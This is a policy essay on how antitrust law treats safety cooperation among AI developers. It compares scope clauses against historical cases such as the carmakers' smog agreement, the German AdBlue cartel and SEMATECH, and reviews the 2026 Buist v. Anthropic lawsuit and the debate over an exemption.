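If the second commenter is right, the exclusion would have done little to slow anyone down, because it would have applied only to the joint project and OpenAI could have continued alone. It would probably have hurt safety. Developers also use human feedback to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and they might have learned to do that later or less well.

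### The case for a capability exclusion and its cost

The antitrust argument for excluding capability work is strong. Developers compete mainly on how good their models are, and customers gain when several companies try different approaches. If the leading developers pooled their capability research, there would be fewer independent attempts, even if nobody discussed prices. An exclusion also discourages companies from using safety as a pretext for commercial collaboration, because they gain little from a project that can't improve their products.

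The other argument is that two rivals who speed up each other's AI progress would leave themselves less time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model in which safety research extends the range of AI capability that people can handle safely, while general AI research pushes the frontier forward. If the frontier moves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one replaces it. Fierce competition also draws people and computing power away from safety.

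This argument supports keeping capability gains out of joint projects, but a scope clause can't slow the race by much because each company remains free to advance frontier capabilities alone.

The main objection to a strict exclusion is that it removes some of the most useful safety work. Using the *Safetywashing* table as a list of exclusions would end cooperation on truthful answers and scalable oversight, but would still allow cooperation on jailbreaks, bias, sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

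Ren and colleagues would defend much of that result. They argue that if a safety property improves whenever models get bigger, researchers should leave it to scaling and work on problems that will persist. That is a good reason to keep joint projects away from average accuracy on factual questions, but not to give up on oversight, since a model that does better on average can still fail in the rare cases that matter most. Ren and colleagues concede that if dangerous edge cases persist as models grow, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them.

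Supporters of the exclusion can also argue that companies don't need to cooperate on profitable work, because each has a strong incentive to do it alone. But developers are reluctant to publish methods that would help their rivals, such as those for scalable oversight, because better supervision also makes better models. If companies aren't allowed to share this work privately either, each must solve the problem alone, and a weaker developer may not solve it at all.

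Following the NCRPA, a clause could exclude only capability gains that are not "reasonably required" for the safety work, instead of banning every gain. A court would then ask whether the partners could have achieved the same safety result while giving each other less, a familiar kind of legal question. For example, two developers studying jailbreaks might have managed by exchanging the attacks but not their training data. The court would need evidence from someone who understood the technique and worked for neither company.

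## Pretext and scope drift in earlier cooperation between rivals

Rivals in other industries have cooperated on safety, and some shared more than the work required. American and German carmakers worked together on exhaust emissions, steel companies voted on a fire-safety code, and American chip makers ran a research consortium whose mission soon changed. None of these rivals used any of the three sample clauses, but their records show what each clause would have permitted.

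### Telling pretext, drift and honest disagreement apart

An agreement rests on pretext if the partners give a safety reason for it but would not have made it without an undisclosed commercial benefit. A company that openly says a joint test program will also save it money has a mixed motive, which may violate an "exclusive purpose" requirement but is not pretext. If the partners conceal a commercial benefit but would have made the same agreement without it, that is not pretext either, because the safety reason still explains their decision.

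Pretext means that the partners' stated reason for cooperating differs from their real one. Scope drift occurs when their present work lies outside what the clause was meant to cover when they signed it. Drift can improve a project, since partners learn what is worth doing.

Honest disagreement is a third case. Two engineers with the same evidence may disagree about whether a device is ready, or whether it prevents enough harm to justify its cost. All three cases can look alike from outside, because the public sees only that a safety measure comes late or never.

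Records made at the time help to distinguish honest disagreement, pretext and scope drift. Engineers who disagree honestly leave test results and technical arguments, and the side that loses the argument can usually still act on its own view. Partners with a pretext tend to need every company to comply, because a single company that doesn't spoils the commercial benefit. An engineer who sincerely thinks a pollution device isn't ready has little reason to stop a rival from fitting it. Scope drift leaves a series of dated decisions that a reviewer can compare with the original text of the agreement.

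### The carmakers' smog agreement

In the early 1950s, researchers identified cars as a source of Los Angeles smog, and California officials pressed the industry to act. On July 1, 1955, the carmakers signed a royalty-free cross-license, which let each use the others' patents on pollution controls. They also promised to exchange all their technical data on such devices through the Automobile Manufacturers Association.

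General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), which the other defendants joined, explains why the companies did not leave pollution control to competition. Controls made cars more expensive and could make their engines run worse, and buyers would not pay extra for them. The companies also needed a common way to measure emissions. These arguments were reasonable, and AI developers make similar ones today for cooperating on safety.

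The arrangement had a second part, however. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), a judge's opinion in later suits over the smog, explains that the companies agreed not to publish development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all consented. Each company could therefore veto another's safety improvement.

In January 1969 the DOJ sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in researching, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from outsiders. Fifteen states made nearly the same accusations the next year, in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They alleged that the companies had agreed to install controls only on a uniform date and had tried at least three times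 to delay installation.

The clearest example was positive crankcase ventilation, which returns gases that leak past an engine's pistons to the engine to burn. According to the states, the companies agreed in 1961 to keep it off cars sold outside California until the 1963 model year, although they could have installed it nationally a year earlier and some were willing to. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports that the government also alleged the companies finally adopted one set of controls only because outside firms had developed similar devices.

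The carmakers denied wrongdoing. General Motors pointed out that they had fitted crankcase controls to 1961 models in California, two years before the state required it. That could mean the companies wanted some experience with the device in one state before installing it in every car, or that they had agreed none of them would be first to install it in the other forty-nine states.

No court decided whether the carmakers' cooperation on pollution controls was a pretext from the start or drifted from its purpose. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970) records that a grand jury investigated for eighteen months and returned no indictment. The companies settled without admitting liability. State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) reports the Attorney General's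 view that a trial might have taken ten years. In 1973 Judge Real assumed, for the sake of argument, that the companies had agreed to delay. He still dismissed more than thirty suits, mostly from states and cities that wanted the companies to fit devices to cars already on the road, because he thought antitrust remedies exist to restore competition and cannot clean the air.

His opinion also contains a sign of honest disagreement. Throughout the cooperation, Chrysler wanted to reduce pollution by modifying the engine instead of attaching a device to it. Such a dispute is healthy when rivals can each try their own idea, but the veto kept the companies from doing so freely.

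A purpose clause for "work to reduce air pollution from cars" would have permitted the research and, at least for years, probably the delay in installing devices. The companies could have said that a common installation date gave engineers time to make the device reliable. A list that named measurement, control devices and patents would have permitted the research but not an agreement on installation dates, so a strict reader could have objected in 1961. The list would have been less useful for objecting to the companies' joint appraisal of outsiders' patents, which arguably falls under the patents topic.

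A conduct exclusion like the NCRPA's, which covers unnecessary restrictions on what members do outside the project, would have exposed the problem earliest. The companies might have defended the secrecy rule as protection for confidential data, but they would have had trouble explaining why joint research required any of them to hold back a finished device. The veto dated from the early years of the cooperation, so someone could have objected well before the first alleged delay. An objector would have had to know about the arrangement, though, and the states claimed that the companies had concealed the conspiracy until the DOJ sued.

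### How the court's order changed

The settlement included a consent decree, a court order to which both sides agree, that worked much like a scope clause. According to Curtis (1982), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, the 1969 version prohibited delay and also barred the companies from sharing confidential emission technology and from presenting a united front to regulators. General Motors complained that the lawsuit had made engineers afraid to cooperate at all, and Chrysler had predicted this when the DOJ sued.

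In 1981 the DOJ agreed to relax the decree. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected, and Judge Curtis set the deal aside because the DOJ had not followed the required procedure for public comment. The replacement appeared a year later as U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). It divides the subject into three parts:

- **Forbidden:** agreements to prevent or limit the development or sale of pollution controls, to delay their installation, to "otherwise restrain individual decisions as to installation dates", or to keep a company from filing its own statement with regulators.
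- **Permitted:** otherwise lawful joint research and development, and joint statements to the government, even if no company adds a statement of its own.
- **Permitted if filed with the DOJ:** agreements to share future patents, restrict publicity about research, appraise outsiders' patents jointly, or demand that an outsider who sells patent rights to one company offer them to the others on equally good terms.

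Thirteen years of experience led the DOJ to drop the ban on sharing technology and keep the ban on delay. The conduct in the third group is hard to judge without the details. Filing lets an enforcer examine them while the agreement is still new, though the parties gained no immunity if the DOJ did not respond.

It is unclear whether the broad 1969 ban did any harm. The carmakers said it would slow research, but in the 1973 proceedings the plaintiffs' own lawyers described them as "competing like crazy". New federal emission limits may explain much of that competition.

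### The German carmakers' tank sizes

Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to develop selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes nitrogen oxides from a diesel car's exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. The law limited those emissions, and a carmaker could compete by staying well below the limit.

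The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the companies from the head of its competition department, summarizes what they did wrong. They coordinated AdBlue tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills, and told each other how much AdBlue they assumed an average car would use.

The size of a car's tank of exhaust-cleaning fluid and the distance a tank must last are ordinary engineering figures that together limit how clean the car can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies agree on a 16-liter tank that must last 16,000 kilometers. Each car can then use only one liter per 1,000 kilometers on average, even if two liters would remove far more pollution. The companies can set this limit without mentioning emissions.

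The Commission found that the exchange removed the companies' uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust beyond the legal requirement, which it called "over-fulfilment" (DieselNet). The technology to do better was available, according to the Commission's statement in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*.

The total fine was €875,189,000, and all the companies acknowledged their part in the cartel, as reported in IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021). Volkswagen's share was about €502 million, according to APA's *EU fines Volkswagen, BMW EUR 875M in antitrust case*, and BMW owed the rest. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Kramer Levin's *Car Emissions Case* notes that Volkswagen and BMW received reductions for settling and a further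 20% reduction. The Commission gave the extra reduction because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

The Commission's 2019 charges against the companies went back to 2006 and also covered particulate filters for petrol cars, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted Legal Territory*. The final decision covered only diesel cars from June 2009, so the case does not show that the rest of the cooperation was a cover for a cartel.

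The letter is especially useful because it lists eight other things the companies did together and gives the department's reasons for not investigating each one further.

| Joint activity | Main reason it raised no concern |
|---|---|
| Building a software platform for AdBlue dosing | Each company supplied its own data for each car model |
| Concentrating joint development on liquid SCR systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies |
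| Standardizing the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, and the car was no less clean |
| Writing specifications for parts | They set minimum quality, and each company could demand more |
| Discussing quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could sell one product for all diesel cars with liquid SCR |
| Discussing how to warn drivers to refill | Buyers were unlikely to choose a car for its warning light |
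| Discussing a refill network | The companies shared only anonymous, combined data on demand |
| Agreeing a common position on new laws | It aimed only to influence legislation |

The letter is not a decision of the Commission itself, and other enforcers might reason differently. The 1969 American decree forbade joint positions before regulators, but the letter allows them so long as the companies don't use them to coordinate what they sell.

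Several of these reasons amount to the same condition, that joint work must leave each company free to do better. The software platform is a good model for AI developers. Two developers could build a shared program for testing models, and each could still decide how thoroughly to test its own and what score to require before release.

A topic list that named "SCR systems" would not have exposed the cartel, because an AdBlue tank is part of an SCR system. A purpose clause would have exposed it once someone asked how a smaller tank reduced pollution, but engineers meeting about tank dimensions had no particular reason to ask. A conduct exclusion might also have failed if it named only prices, output and market division. The NCRPA's exclusion of other restrictions on members' activities would probably have applied, and a ban on agreeing how far to exceed a legal requirement would have applied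 from June 2009.

The affair looks more like drift than pretext. The meetings addressed real technical questions and produced useful common standards, and nobody seems to have invented a safety reason for the tank sizes. The companies moved from jointly designing a system to agreeing on how well it would work. The Commission could fine them without proving that the original cooperation was a sham.

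### The steel companies' vote on plastic pipe

The U.S. Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* involved a safety standard. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose members include industry, insurers and public officials, publishes a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. The code approved steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires inside a building. Indian Head made a cheaper, more flexible conduit from PVC plastic, and in 1980 it asked the association to approve that too.

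One of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed a majority at the annual meeting, where any member could vote. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, arranged with other steel interests to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join and vote against plastic, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and travel. Allied's recruits included staff from divisions that sold no electrical products, and a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

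PVC gives off toxic fumes when it burns, so an engineer could honestly have opposed the proposal on safety grounds. But few of the recruits had the technical papers they needed to follow the discussion, and none of them spoke. A jury found the steel group's conduct an unreasonable restraint of trade, and the Supreme Court refused to give it the antitrust immunity that lobbying receives. The Court accepted that companies with a stake may argue their case to a standards body with accurate evidence, but they risk liability when they fill the body with voters who share their commercial interest.

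This is the clearest pretext of the four cases, and the sample clauses are nearly useless against it. A topic list would have permitted the vote because it concerned fire safety. A purpose clause would also have permitted it, until someone investigated the voters, because the vote's stated purpose was to protect people from fire. Excluding agreements to keep a product out of the code would have been too broad, because a safety code has to be able to reject dangerous products.

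Allied had also obeyed the association's rules on membership and voting. A rule requiring voters to disclose who paid for them to attend, or limiting the votes shared by a company and its agents, would have exposed the plan before the meeting. Such rules govern who makes a decision, regardless of its subject.

### SEMATECH's new mission

The last case involved no misconduct. In 1987 fourteen American semiconductor companies, worried about Japanese competition, founded the research consortium SEMATECH. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, and the members matched it. They planned to develop and share better methods of making chips.

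The members were rivals, however, and manufacturing methods were among their most valuable secrets. Within a few years the consortium had turned mainly to the companies that supplied the members' chip-making machines, paying for equipment development and agreeing on what the machines should do. Better machines helped every member without requiring any of them to reveal its own methods. LSI Logic and Micron Technology left in 1992, partly because they disliked the new direction. In the second half of the 1990s the consortium gave up its federal money and let foreign chip makers take part.

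This was drift only in a loose sense, because the members changed course openly and those who disagreed could leave. A purpose clause such as "to strengthen American chip manufacturing" would have covered both the old mission and the new one, and would have conflicted with the members' plans only when the foreign companies joined. A list that named manufacturing methods would have forced the members to vote on an amendment when money began to go to equipment suppliers. The list would therefore have exposed the change earliest, though the members were already open about it.

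In a 1996 paper, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared research spending, as a share of sales, at SEMATECH members and at other American chip companies before and after the consortium began. They estimated that SEMATECH had reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year, or roughly 9 percent.

Irwin and Klenow estimated that joining Sematech led members to cut their research spending. They thought this supported the view that members had stopped duplicating one another's experiments, so that each dollar bought more research. But spending would also have fallen if the members had simply competed less hard, and a regulator can't fully separate the two explanations using this estimate. Like other such comparisons, it may also be biased, because the companies that joined were mostly large and may have been about to change their spending anyway.

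### What each clause would have done

| Case | Purpose test | Topic list | Capability exclusion | Conduct exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smog agreement | Permits until someone proves motive | Permits the research but not the installation dates | Permits | Excludes the veto over finished devices |
| AdBlue tanks | Permits until someone asks how the tank size helps | Permits | Permits | Excludes if it covers product features |
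| Vote on conduit | Permits until someone investigates the voters | Permits | Permits | Excludes only if it covers voting |
| SEMATECH | Permits until foreign companies join | Requires an amendment for the new mission | Excludes from the start | Permits |

The capability exclusion performs worst in the table. It would have stopped SEMATECH, whose whole aim was to make its members better at manufacturing, and would have done nothing in the three cases that went wrong. In those cases, the carmakers and steel companies held back a safer or cheaper product, which a rule against helping one another improve does not prohibit. Such an exclusion may still be useful against AI developers who trade training methods under the heading of safety, but the cases in the table contain no example of that.

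The conduct exclusion does best in the table, but only in the car cases, and in one of those only if the drafter had thought to cover more than prices and output.

### Agreements on timing and effort as a warning sign

Both groups of carmakers agreed, or allegedly agreed, on when to introduce a safety measure or how much of it to provide. An investigator would therefore be partly right to treat any agreement on timing, or on a limit on effort, as the best warning sign that safety cooperation has gone wrong.

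In the smog case the companies did agree to a ceiling, but their veto over one another's devices was visible before they agreed on any date. In the diesel case the ceiling was only an effect of two engineering figures, so an investigator searching the minutes for a limit on emissions might have found nothing. In the conduit case there was no agreed ceiling, so looking for one would have missed the clearest abuse of the four. SEMATECH's members spent less on research without agreeing to, so a rule that treated falling effort as proof of a ceiling would have produced a false alarm.

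Agreements on timing are also common in honest safety work. When researchers find a flaw in software that many companies use, the companies often agree to keep it secret until a shared date so they can all have a fix ready before attackers learn of it.

A narrower sign fits the cases better, namely that an agreement stops a member from doing more for safety, or doing it sooner, than its partners. The veto in the smog arrangement and the tank sizes show this sign. The software platform, the minimum specifications for parts and the common repair date do not, provided that a company with an urgent reason may act earlier. American and European enforcers reached much the same rule decades apart. The 1982 judgment protects each company's own decision on installation dates, and the European letter repeatedly relies on each company's freedom to go further. This sign also misses the conduit vote,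 because its victim was an outsider.

A slowdown among AI developers, like the one alleged in the pending class action, doesn't fit easily into this pattern. The carmakers held back the safety device itself, so competition among them would have produced cleaner cars. Supporters of a slowdown want to hold back the product because they think, as the engineers did in *National Society of Professional Engineers*, that competition makes it more dangerous. Their purpose is to agree on timing, and cynical partners would write the same agreement as honest ones. The agreement therefore helps in judging their legal risk but is almost no help in judging whether they are sincere.

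The narrower sign, whether developers give up the freedom to be more careful, is still useful for judging the details of an agreement. Suppose three developers agree that none will release a new model until it has passed 30 days of testing. Each remains free to test for longer. If they also agree that nobody will test for longer than 30 days, or publish a new safeguard without the others' consent, they have copied the worst part of the smog arrangement. Even without those added terms, the promise to delay release may be an unlawful restriction of output. The European letter doesn't resolve that question, since the minimum standards allowed in it did not keep any car off the market.

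### Where the four cases stop

The diesel cartel is enough to show that rivals can restrict a safety feature while discussing only topics on a sensible list. But these four cases can't show how often pretext or scope drift occurs, because they are known only through a government lawsuit, a jury verdict, or the public money and economists' attention that a consortium drew. Thousands of harmless joint projects left no such record, and some of them surely included agreements on dates. Measuring how reliable any warning sign is would require a sample of collaborations chosen without regard to how they ended. The notices that the government publishes under the NCRPA could provide a starting point.

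The evidence also varies in quality. Only the conduit case went to a jury, and nobody proved the central accusation about smog. The German companies admitted their part in exchange for lower fines, which gave them a reason not to contest doubtful points. A clause that excludes AdBlue tank sizes is also much easier to write after reading about the cartel than it would have been in 2009, when a lawyer would have seen a routine meeting about parts.

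Regulators also limited car emissions in grams of pollutant, so the Commission could say precisely what it meant to do better than the law required. No comparable limit exists for how well an AI model must resist jailbreaks or how closely its developer must contain it during a test. An enforcer who suspected that AI developers had agreed not to exceed some level of safety would first have to establish what that level was.

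## Who decides whether a project is in scope

A company lawyer is usually the first to apply a scope clause, often while an engineer waits for an answer. Years later a rival, a government investigator or a jury may apply it to the same project, with more evidence and more time. The wording affects which of them will object, and few of them can fix a bad definition.

### When the partners disagree

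Suppose three developers promise to share their defenses against jailbreaks. One finds a training method that halves the number of successful attacks and also improves its model's coding. If the agreement excludes work that improves capabilities, that developer can cite the exclusion and withhold the method. The other two may suspect it of protecting a product, but they can't check without the experimental results. Under a purpose test, or a list that names jailbreak resistance, the developer couldn't withhold the method on those grounds. The partners could avoid a deadlock by having any withheld method sent to an outside tester, who would measure the gain in capability and tell them only whether the exclusion applies.

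Withholding information is a breach only if the members have promised to share it. Most scope clauses permit sharing but don't require it, so a member that withholds information breaks no rule, though the others may stop contributing once they notice.

Accusations of commercial use arise mostly when an agreement defines scope by purpose, especially if it also limits what recipients may do afterwards. Say a member shares 10,000 jailbreaks for safety work, and a rival's next model is much better at following complicated instructions. The rival may have trained on the shared prompts far more than safety required, or it may have bought better data elsewhere. Its training records would show which, but no developer will open those to a competitor. The partners therefore need an independent auditor, and they should choose one at the start, because they will struggle to agree on one after an accusation.

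Topic lists cause arguments about what to add. If every member must consent, the leader in a subject can block its addition, while under majority voting the others can add a topic that covers a member's most valuable secret. Under an opt-in rule, the members that want a new topic pursue it, and the rest neither contribute nor receive anything. This also avoids failed votes, which a plaintiff could exploit. However, a developer with little to offer may be left out of the groups it most needs to join.

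A dispute inside a collaboration can also become an antitrust case. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), an office-supply retailer sued a buying cooperative that had expelled it without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal unless the retailer showed that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something competitors needed. A group of the leading AI developers comes much closer to that description than an office-supply cooperative does, particularly if the group holds the only large collection of recent jailbreaks. Members who expel a partner, or refuse to admit a new one, should write down their reasons at the time.

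### What enforcers have to prove

When the rule of reason applies and no exemption does, an enforcer must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show that it benefits competition, and the enforcer can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit. A narrow scope clause helps the companies answer that reply, because it is evidence that they restricted no more than they needed to. The July 2026 bill would change this order by requiring companies that rely on its exemption to prove their purpose.

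When an agreement defines scope by purpose, the parties to a dispute search for documents that show intent. Even under the rule of reason, judges use evidence of intent to predict a restraint's effects, although a good motive doesn't excuse a harmful restraint. Company lawyers know this and tend to tell staff to write less down. That can hurt honest partners, who will later need records from the time to show why they began the project.

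Under a topic list, a technical witness can usually say whether a shared file belongs under a heading, unless the heading is vague.

Enforcing a capability exclusion requires technical knowledge that the antitrust agencies mostly lack, because their staff are largely lawyers and economists. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that weighing lost competition against other benefits is "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies". Measuring whether a training method has raised a model's general ability is surely even further outside their expertise.

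Courts can bring in technical experts. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who had earlier found Google liable over its advertising technology, ordered six years of oversight by a compliance monitor and a technical committee, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A similar committee could test whether a disputed training method breaches an exclusion. But her order came more than three years after the government sued, so AI developers who want such help in time to use it would have to set up the committee themselves when they sign their agreement.

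### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Customers can sue without any enforcer's permission. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, the class action over the slowdown, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary whose text Hetzscholdt credits to ChatGPT-5.6, gives the docket number as 3:26-cv-10693.

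The plaintiffs allege that the coordinated slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that most of the coordination took place on September 12, the day of Amodei's essay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they say it began in July, after the leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Hetzscholdt's commentary says the complaint describes a working group that has operated since July.

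The plaintiffs argue that antitrust law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court held in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). They don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This concession was prudent, because antitrust law generally exempts lobbying.

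Plaintiffs' first difficulty is proving that an agreement exists. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by competitors isn't enough. An executive who publicly endorses a rival's essay may be accepting a proposal or just giving an opinion. The alleged working group therefore matters more, although a group that only discussed how to test models would be harmless.

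The second difficulty is proving harm. Customers of a price-fixing cartel can compare what they paid with the price before the cartel, but these subscribers must show how much better their chatbots would have become if the companies had kept racing. They sued six days after the essay appeared, which left little time for a product to fall behind.

A scope clause would not have prevented the suit. But if the companies had signed an agreement that permitted joint testing and left each member free to set its own release dates, they could have shown it to the judge early. The plaintiffs would then have had to allege a second agreement that contradicted the first.

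The case has so far been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and send its dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Arbitration would add another decider, a private arbitrator who would judge whether the companies' cooperation was lawful, usually for one customer at a time. Other courts would not have to follow the decision. The November ruling that Mathur-Ashton reported went against SpaceXAI on separation.

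### The 2026 argument over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated the companies' talks "or at least" enabled them. Officials would not have to take part, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News quotes him.

Taken literally, that is a topic list for conversations. It would let developers discuss a limit on computing power but would not clearly protect any limit they agreed on. According to Koenig, the companies sought a broad exemption that would cover the slowdown itself. Supporters and critics of "the waiver" may therefore be thinking of different scope clauses, and some of the hostility in Washington makes more sense as a response to the broader one.

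OpenAI believes some work can start at once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei by welcoming a federal framework for safety requirements, but said "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to Tom's Hardware. He is probably right about common testing methods. Asking for protection for a slowdown is consistent with that view because a slowdown, unlike a testing method, restricts output.

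At an event in Washington, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," as quoted by Mondaq. He worries that large developers, protected by an antitrust exemption, will help write rules that small ones can't afford to follow. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has the same worry. He accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety and said that the argument was about who writes the guardrails and "who gets to participate", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

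Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and that AI is not exempt from them. Her argument works well for everyday harm, such as bad medical advice, because an injured customer can sue, but less well for a catastrophe that no court could compensate. It also doesn't help a developer that thinks slowing down alone means losing its customers to a more reckless rival. Khan could reply that a regulation binding every developer would solve that problem without a private agreement, and one of the Chamber's respondents recommended such a regulation.

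Kanter, the DOJ's former antitrust chief, considers joint security work lawful but said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". Woodward, who now runs the antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for collaboration and said that anyone at a frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". All four officials, from administrations of both parties, doubt that an exemption is necessary, and none has called ordinary threat-sharing illegal.

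Hanley and Rao reject the companies' request for an exemption but propose a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

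The officials are persuasive about what a court would probably decide. But a lawyer advising a developer also has to consider who might sue before a court rules, because an official's opinion in a speech doesn't prevent a class action.

### Guidance that an agency can withdraw

From 2000 until December 2024, companies could consult the agencies' guidelines on collaboration among competitors. In them, as Felstead recounts, the agencies accepted that rivals sometimes need to work together and that consumers may benefit through cheaper or better products. The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them and told businesses to look at the statutes and court decisions. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

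Anthropic had already called that year for regulators to issue guidance on which forms of safety coordination current law permitted. It did so in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises the president on technology policy. The antitrust agencies consulted the public in 2026 about new guidance on collaboration, and in September the DOJ was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety in particular. The Chamber's experts were still asking for such guidance in their answers, published on November 17.

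The Chamber asked whether a safety agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection. Most respondents opposed an exemption, and many of those wanted guidance instead. One expert feared that technology would make a statute obsolete and that the statute would reflect the politics of the month in which Congress passed it. The expert admitted that guidance has the same weaknesses but considered them less serious because an agency can amend it.

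The respondent is right about amendment, but a well-worded statute can last, as the NCRPA has since 1984. The 2000 guidelines were easy to amend, yet the agencies left them unchanged for decades and then withdrew them within a day. A company three years into a joint project might reasonably prefer an old statute to guidance that the agencies could withdraw after an election.

Guidance also can't do everything its supporters want, because an agency cannot create an exemption. Mondaq compares such guidance with the FTC's 2025 policy statement on workers who organize, which explained how the agency understood an exemption that Congress had already written. If the government issued the waiver that Amodei asked for without a new statute, it would be promising only that its own lawyers would not sue. Judges might find the government's reasoning persuasive, but the *Buist* plaintiffs could still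 have filed the same complaint.

A notification under the NCRPA limits what private plaintiffs can recover, so a lawyer should usually make that filing before seeking favorable guidance.

### Lawyers in the room and scope committees

Many trade associations have an antitrust lawyer attend meetings between competitors. The lawyer approves the agenda, listens, and stops the conversation if it strays. No one else can decide as quickly. A rule that excludes specific conduct suits this job best, because anyone can notice when someone mentions a price or a release date.

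Lawyers are less useful for the other kinds of clause. If an engineer says that a model "crossed the biology threshold last Tuesday," the lawyer has to know enough about development schedules to realize that a release may be close. The remark sounds routine, as the German carmakers' talk of tank sizes would have. No one can judge by listening whether a training method will raise general ability.

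The partners need a committee to repair the scope clause, because a lawyer attending their meetings can't. The committee would need the power to interpret the scope, approve projects and propose amendments. It might meet every two weeks, with one technical member from each company and a chair from outside the companies. It would be slower than a lawyer but could ask for measurements.

The committee itself needs firm limits, because regular meetings where rivals discuss what to work on would interest an antitrust enforcer. Mondaq advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, keep their decisions independent, control participation and consider whom the project might exclude. The committee may decide whether a project belongs in the collaboration, but it must never decide whether a member may do the work alone. The smog agreement went wrong on this point because the carmakers' consent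 rule covered each company's own devices.

Dated, written decisions would make scope drift easier to see, though they would help a plaintiff if the reasons in them were bad.

### Business review letters

Before starting a project, a company can ask the DOJ's Antitrust Division for a business review letter. The company describes the planned conduct and provides relevant documents, and the division states whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Respondents to the Chamber recommended both, and one stressed that replies should be prompt.

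Antitrust agencies don't have to take months to reply to requests for guidance. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer requests related to the disease within seven days of receiving the information they needed. They could make the same promise for AI safety without legislation, if they assigned the staff.

As with a notification under the NCRPA, the companies' own description sets the scope, so two developers who describe a plan to exchange jailbreaks have no assurance about exchanging training data. A capability exclusion is hard to apply here because the division would have to answer before anyone could measure the project's effect on capabilities. The division could much more easily review a list of the files the developers intend to exchange, with a conduct exclusion.

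The letter process works well for correcting a definition before work begins, because the division's lawyers can ask questions and companies can rewrite a proposal that worries the lawyers. Afterwards, the division can change its mind. In 2015 it told the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, that it had no plans to challenge a change to the association's patent policy. In 2020, under different leaders, it wrote that some of its analysis was out of date and that others had wrongly treated the 2015 letter as an endorsement.

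The division's leadership is also unsettled. Woodward took over direct supervision in late June 2026 without a formal announcement or Senate consultation, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. In July, President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division. A developer that accepts Woodward's offer of a meeting should ask for the answer in writing and expect to explain it to whoever runs the division next.

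### Defense Production Act agreements

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, allows competitors to cooperate under a "voluntary agreement" that the government has approved. Companies have a defense against antitrust claims if they followed the agreement's terms and did not set out to violate antitrust law. According to a primer on Mondaq, this protection is stronger than the NCRPA's but comes with much more oversight.

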